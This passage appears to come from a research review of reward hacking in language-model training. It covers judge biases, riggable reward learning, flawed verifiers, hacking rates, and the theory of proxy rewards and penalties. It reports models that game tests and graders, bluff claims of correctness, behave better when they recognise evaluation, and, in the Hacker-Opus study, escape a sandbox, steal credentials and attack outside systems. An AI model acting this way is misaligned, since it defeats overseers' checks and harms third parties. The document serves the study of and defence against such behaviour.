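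To test the critics' argument more directly, the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours that Dynalize had identified. They collected pairs of counselling replies to the same prompt. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, then trained a new policy using the resulting reward model.

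The new policy also hacked this reward model. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize's penalties again improved the results. Retraining had barely changed the reward model's accuracy on its own test set, from 78.48 to 78.61 percent.

Baldo and colleagues say that the 15 penalties discovered with the new reward model were mostly different from the earlier ones. But at least six look similar to earlier ones, including those for stacked questions, repeating the patient's words and offering a menu of options, so retraining may have only partly removed the original biases. There were also new, opposite faults. Many of the original penalties were for padding, but one of the new ones was for curt replies such as "Night." The extra training pairs may have taught the reward model to overrate brevity.

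In this experiment, one round of refitting on thousands of examples aimed at known faults did not prevent hacking or match the results of adding penalties. Other settings of the reward model's parameters might still work. The accuracy figures don't measure how far the new model had learned to mark down the listed behaviours, and choosing preferred replies by their original scores may have preserved some of the old biases. The researchers also retrained the model only once and then froze it. Cooper, which refitted its reward model at every step, avoided a collapse in mathematics, although it had an answer checker to supply correct labels.

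It also does not show that the penalties had to evolve, because the researchers did not train a policy with Dynalize's final list of penalties in force from the start. The EvoRS researchers did do this with their final reward.

### Errors that the judge and the policy share

In all these systems, language models find the faults, score the responses and grade the finished policy. If they all score responses with a particular fault too highly, training can amplify that fault while every score improves. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same problem with human judges. Developers usually test a reward model by asking whether people approve of the resulting policy, but human approval was also the training signal, so the test tends to fail in the same cases as the training.

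One of the MPO experiments may be an example. On summaries of US legislation, GPT-4o preferred a policy trained with a rubric that GPT-4o itself had refined to the MPO policy, with ratings of 1149 and 1079. Yet the MPO summaries shared more words with human-written summaries. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured the results of its own rubric, but they did not test this.

GLM 5.2 both wrote Dynalize's penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations. Dynalize's lead late in training was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as the grader, and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two. All three graders in the EvoRS experiments also ranked EvoRS first. This agreement makes it unlikely that one model's quirks explain the results, but the graders could all miss the same fault.

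Graders that see one response at a time are especially likely to miss repetition across responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that one policy earned a high rating from the gold-standard judge even though 94 percent of its outputs opened with the same line. Evaluators can find this kind of fault with a simple count, but only if they think to look for it.

Human checks were limited. In the EvoRS work, people labelled 60 outputs for hacking, and two of the AI auditors agreed with them about 90 percent of the time. People also ranked 20 groups of writing samples and agreed with a panel of AI judges on 71 percent of pairs. The AI judges were therefore reasonable substitutes for people on those samples, but these tests did not measure whether people prefer the final policies.

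*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a more direct test. It trains a policy against a weaker, frozen judge on questions whose answers the researchers know but don't use in the reward. If the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as training continues, the policy has learned to mislead it. This test can't be used for counselling or fiction, which don't have answer keys.

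The danger is probably greatest when none of the training signal comes from outside the system. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a rubric writer on comparisons built entirely from the policy's own outputs, with no human labels, separate reward model or stronger teacher. If its method of building those comparisons favours a fault, no outside judgement can correct it.

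### Can a policy influence what its reward becomes?

A reward that responds to the policy's behaviour also creates a risk that the policy will do better by changing the reward than by earning it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, and the child adopts whichever goal the parent names. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can set the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

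They call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if, at every stage, the average reward function that the agent will end up with is the same whatever it does. At the start, this means that

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar R_h$$

has the same value for every policy $\pi$. Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $\bar R_h$ is the average of the reward functions the agent might adopt after that history. In the example, the sum is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father, so the process is riggable.

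Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this problem, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking either. Staying undecided let it count half the banker's reward, and it went straight to the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the reward its parents would have given it. When the parents disagreed, the agent took a detour to hear its mother say "banker", although going directly to the money would have scored higher on both reward functions.

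An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that colour to win. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The agent is still equally likely to be given either goal, but it can now succeed by losing on purpose. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter condition, "uninfluenceable", which requires the reward to depend only on facts outside the agent's control. They warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

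MPO, EvoRS and Dynalize all appear to be riggable in this sense, since a policy that never said "Okay" would never have received a penalty for it. But their training gives the policy little direct incentive to exploit this, because each response earns credit only for its score under the current reward, not for its effect on later penalties. The agents in the grid experiment, by contrast, earned credit for the reward function they ended up with.

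Influence is still possible without that incentive. Faults that GLM 5.2 overlooks go unpenalised and can spread, so training may favour the faults that GLM 5.2 is least able to recognise. The policy that claimed to have satisfied its rubric shows that training can teach a model to write text that sways a judge. Similar text might also sway the model that writes the penalties. None of the three experiments tests for either effect.

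As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward that the process would have learned if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For Dynalize, developers could base the penalties on the responses of a separate policy trained only on the reward model. The main policy could not influence those penalties. They would cover habits such as "Okay", but would miss any new exploit that the main policy discovered once the penalties were in force.

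## Do automatic checks in place of preference scores prevent hacking?

Mathematics problems, programming tasks and many office jobs done on a computer have results that a program can check. For these tasks, developers can drop the preference score altogether. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each attempt and returns the reward, which in the simplest case is

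$$r(x,y) = V(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

For a mathematics problem, $V$ compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs tests. For an agent that works on a computer, it may inspect the files the agent leaves behind. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. RLVR is also the largest structural change to the reward in common use, because it replaces a prediction of what a judge would like with a measured result.

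### What a verifier leaves out

A verifier gives the same reward to two solutions that reach the same correct answer, even if one takes ten lines and the other a hundred, and it gives nothing for compliments to the user. It therefore removes the bias toward length, flattery and confident wording that reward models learn from judges. But it doesn't discourage these habits, as the long, repetitive solutions in *Stop Summation* showed.

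Longer answers also have an advantage when a judge grades them against a rubric. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

A verifier that checks only the result also rewards correct answers regardless of how the policy reached them. A policy that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options earns full marks a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning it writes above the guess. Similarly, if the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass even if it can't sort anything else. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a verifier can reward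 code that doesn't do its job if the verifier runs only tests the policy can see, or accepts printed output as evidence of correctness.

Some verifiers check one kind of claim but accept another without checking it. In the code task in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model earns reward for declaring a program correct, even if it gives no evidence and the program is faulty. The honest alternative for a faulty program is to search for a case in which it fails, but the search doesn't always succeed. Suppose declaring the program correct and finding a failure each earn 1 point, the model must choose which to attempt, and its search succeeds on 30 percent of faulty programs. On those faulty programs, declaring them correct earns 1 point and searching earns 0.3 on average, so training teaches the model to bluff.

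Adjusting the point values can fix this flaw, at least in the invented example. If the bare declaration earned 0.2 points, searching would be the better choice on faulty programs. But the designer would need to know the model's success rate to set that value, and a weaker model that succeeded only 10 percent of the time would still bluff.

### Generous errors and strict errors

Verifiers can accept wrong work or reject correct work. Suppose a policy can solve a problem honestly 20 percent of the time, or use a shortcut that always passes the tests. If each pass gives a reward of 1, the shortcut averages 1 and honest work averages 0.2, so training favors the shortcut. If a different verifier blocks the shortcut but also rejects half of all correct solutions, honest work averages only 0.1, but the shortcut gets no reward, so training favors honest work, though progress is slow.

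Math-Verify, the checker used in Cooper, mostly errs on the strict side, which may help to explain why training on its verdicts went well.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares the effects of verifiers that are too generous and verifiers that are too strict. Its experiments use policy gates, which are rules written as executable programs. These let a program check both a model's decision and the reason for it, which ordinary verifiers for mathematics and code can't do. The researchers corrupted the verifier in seven ways, each affecting a single stage of the reward calculation, and trained models with 4 billion parameters. Across four verifiers, the harm rose 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when the verifier was too generous as when it was too strict. The experiments cover one kind of task and one training method, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

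Rewarding only the decision also left little to learn from after a few steps, because the reward had already reached its ceiling. Two attempts that made the same right decision but gave different reasons received the same reward.

### Why difficult tasks invite shortcuts

Hacking depends on both the verifier and the difficulty of the task. Suppose training scores eight attempts at a problem relative to one another, as it did for the medical search agent. If seven attempts fail honestly and one passes through a shortcut, the shortcut scores about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and there is no honest solution to reward. If four of the other seven had solved the problem properly, the shortcut and the four honest solutions would each score only about 0.8 standard deviations above average.

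This fits experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that trained models with about 1 billion parameters to study hacking. The models were least prone to hacking on tasks of moderate difficulty. When a task was too hard, hacking became the main way to gain reward. Developers who want to improve a strong model have to give it hard problems, so they can't use only moderate ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (August 2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as RLVR has grown. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI models working on very difficult security problems attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

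### When hacking spreads beyond the task

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that when a policy learns to exploit tests in production coding environments, the hacking can spread to broader misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows their procedure closely with public materials. In the second study, the researchers introduce the hacks through prompts or extra training documents, then run reinforcement learning on programming-contest problems with deliberately vulnerable checks, leaving out the easy problems.

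Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the same danger on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They think a real training run could plausibly look like this at a company that had not worked to prevent and detect hacking.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack its reward during training. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox (the isolated area it was supposed to work in), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked outside systems even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint that training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

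Hacker-Opus looked well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a high-scoring way to misbehave. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This pattern resembles what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Such a model would pass many ordinary safety tests, and Qi and colleagues say its misalignment is very hard to see in normal behavioural evaluations.

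The researchers tentatively conclude that hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent security incidents. A comparison with the starting checkpoint can't separate the effect of learning to hack from that of a lot of additional reinforcement learning. But it does show that a flawed verifier can do much more harm than causing a few wrong answers on its own tasks.

### How often current models hack

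Hacking is easier to measure when testers plant the opportunity for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known loopholes to tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer, and software detects any use of them. In an earlier version of the idea, opening a hidden solution file counted as a hack. Nobody has to judge the agent's intentions, but the method can't detect loopholes that the designers didn't plant.

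OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would take a forbidden shortcut. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a security benchmark, and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models were not allowed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3 percent of the time.

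OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and that it did not build training environments to target this test. So the result is some evidence that the effect of penalising cheating can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But OpenAI also changed other parts of training, including the pretraining data, so the reward may not explain the whole drop.

The improvement was smaller on more ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and had an automatic monitor flag misbehaviour. The monitor gave lower-severity flags to 13.62 percent of Astra's attempts and 19.46 percent of Sol's. It flagged Astra less often than Sol for reward hacking and other categories, but more often for searching for credentials.

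Anthropic's models have improved on some tests too. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an independent test of newer models on a benchmark full of planted shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30 percent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that also found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

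These rates come from different tests, many designed to provoke cheating, so they aren't comparable and don't measure how often models cheat in normal use.

The low rate for Fable 5.2 looks less impressive on closer inspection. In solutions that peralice first suspected the graders had flagged by mistake, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. It also exploited a flawed grader on a task with no planted trap. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to more recognisable traps.

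Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises the same doubt about the planted-shortcut result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped at least one of Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. It points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

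### Repairing the verifier

Developers can look for a verifier's mistakes before any model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies fuzzing, a method from software security that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see where it fails. Here the program is the verifier, and a failure is a bad answer that it accepts.

When a test suite accepts bad code, the natural repair is to add a test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines a common way to automate this:

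1. One language model writes a patch (a change to the code) that passes the existing tests but behaves differently from the reference solution.
2. Another writes a new test to catch it.
3. A third judges whether the new test would block the bad patch.

The researchers checked the third step by running the tests. A real repair has to accept the reference solution and reject the bad patch. The judge had labeled a patch as blocked in 61 cases that could be settled by running the code, and it was wrong in 30 of them. Even among the 42 tests that had already accepted the reference solution, it was wrong on 16. The judge labeled seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

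The numbers are small, but a developer who trusted the judge would have started training with six faulty tasks marked as fixed. These errors come from reintroducing a language model's opinion into a system whose main advantage was not needing one. Running each new test against the bad patch would have caught them.

Like the repetition detector in *Stop Summation*, even a real repair covers only the exploits someone has found. To show that a repair reduces hacking overall, researchers would need to compare policies trained on the original tests with policies trained on the repaired ones.

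Google's advice for AlphaEvolve shows what hardening involves in practice. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well on an evaluator the user supplies. The language model doesn't learn from the score, but the search puts the same optimization pressure on the evaluator as training would. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes three risks.

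| Risk | Suggested remedy | What the remedy changes |
|---|---|---|
| The search raises one part of a weighted score and ignores the rest | Lower that part's weight, using two or three trial runs | Reward parameters |
| The search accepts a penalty because breaking the constraint pays more | Raise the penalty substantially, then state in the task description that such solutions are invalid | Reward parameters, then instructions |
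| The search finds inputs that produce falsely high scores | Fix the random seeds and test the winners on data kept aside | Evaluation procedure |

The remedy for ignored constraints, telling the model that a solution is invalid "regardless of score", is weaker than it needs to be because the evaluator can still give that solution a high score. An evaluator that returned no score for solutions that violate a constraint would enforce the constraint, and the same guidance recommends this for programs that contain forbidden commands.

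Google Cloud also recommends checking that the program has changed only the part it was allowed to change, running it twice on the same input to confirm the output is identical, and keeping the scoring code in a file the model can't see. A program that finishes within microseconds is suspect because it has probably stored the answer. Each check blocks one known trick but can add errors of its own. For example, a minimum run time might reject a solution that really is that fast. Fixed random seeds make the scores repeatable, but they also let the search fit those particular seeds, so the test on separate data matters more.

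### Changing the instructions or the data

A lower hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean the reward has improved. The table shows how often models hacked or went out of bounds with and without a short addition to their instructions. For the first four rows, the addition told the model not to hack. For the Fable models, it said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Astra, it made clear that internet access was off limits in a simulated security challenge run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

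| Model and test | Without the addition (%) | With the addition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Fable 5.1, task with a planted shortcut | 57 | 53 |
| Fable 5.2, task with a planted shortcut | 34 | 7 |
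| GPT-6 Astra, attacks on outside targets | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The tests and graders stayed the same in each row, so a shortcut that worked before would still have worked. Most hacking rates fell, some dramatically. But Opus 4.6 hacked more on computer-use tasks when its instructions forbade it, and Prime Intellect also found that telling a model not to hack can make it hack more. Adding detail about the intended behaviour sometimes encouraged hacking too, so clearer instructions don't reliably reduce it.

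Fable 5.2 took the shortcut far less often with the added sentence, which revealed that someone was measuring behaviour but didn't forbid anything. This suggests that the model knew the shortcut was unwelcome and took it more often when it had less reason to think anyone would count it.

Training data can have similar effects. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack without demonstrating any hacks (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). This training increased or decreased the models' later hacking, depending on the documents.

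Another technique, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in that setting. The aim is to keep the model from learning, when it hacks, that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Qi and colleagues recommend the technique to limit the consequences of hacking that other defences miss. They also recommend having human testers attack the environments and monitoring training transcripts.

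None of these changes repairs a faulty test, so if training continues on that test, any attempt that uses the shortcut still earns full reward. Prime Intellect found that reinforcement learning can amplify even behaviour that almost never occurs at first, so an instruction that makes hacking rare may only delay it.

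## Can any imperfect reward be optimised safely?

Repairing a fault improves a reward, but a guarantee against hacking has to cover every fault that remains. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a guarantee would require. They call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

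$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ would raise the proxy but lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it cannot lower the true reward, whatever path training follows.

### Why a small error is enough

Suppose the courier's owner subtracts 2.5 points for each near miss instead of the correct 5.

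| Choice | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 5 | 5 |
| Route B | −7.5 | 0 |
| Route C | 0 | 0 |
| A or B, on a coin toss | −1.25 | 2.5 |

If the robot can only pick one of the three routes, this proxy is unhackable. It gives B and C the same score although C is better, but it never reverses the true order. Once the robot can also choose between A and B by coin toss, the proxy is hackable, because the coin toss scores higher than C but has a lower true reward. A penalty of 4 doesn't fix this, because the coin toss still scores 0.25. For any penalty other than exactly 5, the proxy ranks some mixture of A and B incorrectly relative to C.

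Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same score, then they rank all the policies in the set identically. Containing an open set means including some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, all reachable, a finite number of actions, at least two, and rewards and policies that depend only on the current state and action.

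The reason is geometric. The average reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. This is a weighted sum of visit counts, and the reward supplies the weights. Each reward therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest, like an arrow in the space of visit counts. If two arrows point in different directions, some movement goes with one and against the other. An open set includes small movements in every direction the environment allows, so it includes a harmful one. For the courier with a penalty of 2.5, the harmful changes are those that gain between 2.5 and 5 points, after the cost of time, for each extra near miss.

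The theorem still applies if we ignore bad policies and consider all those close to the best on the proxy. It also applies to the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each state. A limit on average cost usually leaves an open set of policies too, so a reward can still be hackable within that limit, although the limit may cap the damage.

### Exceptions to the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as the three routes without the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set and any true reward, there is a nontrivial unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to their result: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse, or treat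 them all as equal.

The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, much as lowering the courier's penalty to 2.5 makes B and C tie. This shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a designer's own proxy may not be suitable. In another example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only choose which rooms to clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

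The theorem applies less clearly to a language model. The model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't represent every small change to its behaviour, and the policies it can represent probably don't contain an open set. Some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies and others don't. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a particular chatbot's reward is hackable, but it gives no reason to assume that the reward is safe.

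Skalse and colleagues also warn that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts reversals between policies of almost equal value, and reversals that training would probably never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable if some bizarre behaviour solved climate change but left the dishes dirty. So although an unhackable reward guarantees that no hacking will occur, training on a hackable one may well not lead to hacking.

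A better but still imperfect reward structure can therefore reduce hacking, but ruling it out entirely requires also limiting which policies are available or how far training goes. Even a perfect reward isn't enough if training happens in an imperfect simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for that case. On large sets of policies, unless policies rank in the same order in the simulator as in reality, some change of policy will look like an improvement in the simulator but be worse in reality.

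### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising an imperfect reward does harm. The researchers generated many small environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, and drew random pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Because the rewards were random, this figure isn't an estimate for rewards that people design, but it supports the warning that a hackable reward won't always lead to hacking.

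The same geometry explains the falls in true reward. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. At first, training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction of the proxy's arrow, and if that arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow, both rewards rise. Eventually the policy reaches a face, perhaps because it already takes some action every time it can. It then has to move along the face, and each further turn takes its direction further from the proxy's arrow. At some point the true reward may start to fall.

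A designer who knows that the two arrows are at most $\theta$ degrees apart can stop in time. A movement can lower the true reward only if it is more than $90 - \theta$ degrees from the proxy's arrow. The rule is therefore to stop at policy $\pi_i$ when

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde R \rVert.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the visit counts. On the right, $\lVert \tilde R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow within the directions the environment allows, which is the fastest possible rate of gain. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate drops below half that maximum.

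In the same environments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would keep rising.

If the designer's estimate of $\theta$ is too low, the policy may do as much damage as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the training data of a learned reward, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also requires estimates of the visit counts, which are noisy and resource-intensive to obtain in large environments.

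### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty in RLHF is another way to limit training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely when a reward makes very large errors. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kt}$ as $t$ grows. Extreme values are then rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve.

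Suppose the proxy rewards of the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting policy below $\varepsilon$. If the true value isn't heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward of such policies can grow without limit while their average true value approaches a level no higher than the starting policy's. A larger $\beta$ doesn't rule out these policies, because their KL penalty can still be close to zero.

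An invented example shows why. Suppose the starting policy produces a response scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy does so with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. These high-scoring responses raise its average reward by at least about 10 points, whatever the value of $t$. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the divergence required in a light-tailed case, where the starting probability is $e^{-t}$.

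| Score threshold $t$ | New policy's responses above it (%) | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the scores have a heavy tail, the policy can push the penalty towards zero by producing ever more extreme scores ever more rarely. The penalty never drops much below 10 with a light tail, because extreme responses are so unlikely at the start.

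Light tails are not enough to make the penalty safe, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest proxy scores come mostly from mediocre responses with lucky errors. Selecting ever higher scores therefore never raises the average true value much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

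Tests on two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggested light tails. The scores of 16,000 chatbot-written texts roughly followed a bell curve, while one test on random text was ambiguous. The best sequence the researchers found when searching for extremely high scores was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, and it would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A better search might find worse cases. Kwa and colleagues think errors related to true value, not heavy tails, probably explain why the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

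Limiting the size of the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 does this automatically, although a shortcut that always passes can still earn the full reward. For other tasks, a cap can create a new problem. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no added incentive to avoid the ruinous one.

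### A guarantee for correlated rewards

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the strict definition of hacking with a more practical one. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, $r$, is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

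This standard is weaker, since a policy whose true reward doubles and then loses half the gain has not hacked its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that, under this definition, the guarantee that PBRR's final policy at least matches its reference policy is enough to rule out hacking.

The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove limits how bad a policy can be. Let $\tilde g$ be the policy's gain over the base policy on the proxy, and $g$ its gain on the true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

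$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far its behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose $r$ is 0.8. If the proxy gain is 1.5 and $\chi^2$ is 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2 and $\chi^2$ to 16, the bound drops to −0.5, so the policy could be worse than the base policy.

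Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which increases much more sharply than KL when a policy adopts behaviour that was rare under the base policy. If a policy spends 10 percent of its time on something the base policy did 0.1 percent of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.37 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 3.1. If the base policy did it only once in a million times, KL rises to 1.06 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to 100.

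The new penalty also measures which states the policy reaches, whereas the usual KL penalty compares its choices in each state. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each choice only a little but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two measurements are equivalent.

The researchers tested the penalties in five environments, four of which appeared in the experiments on repairing rewards. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

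| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

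Every policy did worse than its base policy without a penalty and better with the chi-squared penalty. For the chatbot, a larger reward model served as the true reward, but with enough training the chatbot could hack that model too.

Such a limit on training can make a faulty reward safer, but it can't supply information the reward lacks. In the pandemic row, the penalty prevented the damage but achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement, because the reward still left out political cost. PBRR learned a correction for the missing cost from comparisons and reached near-optimal performance on this task.

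The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy better than the base policy. It also doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does. The results in the table use the best penalty strength for each environment, and finding it required measurements of the true reward.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

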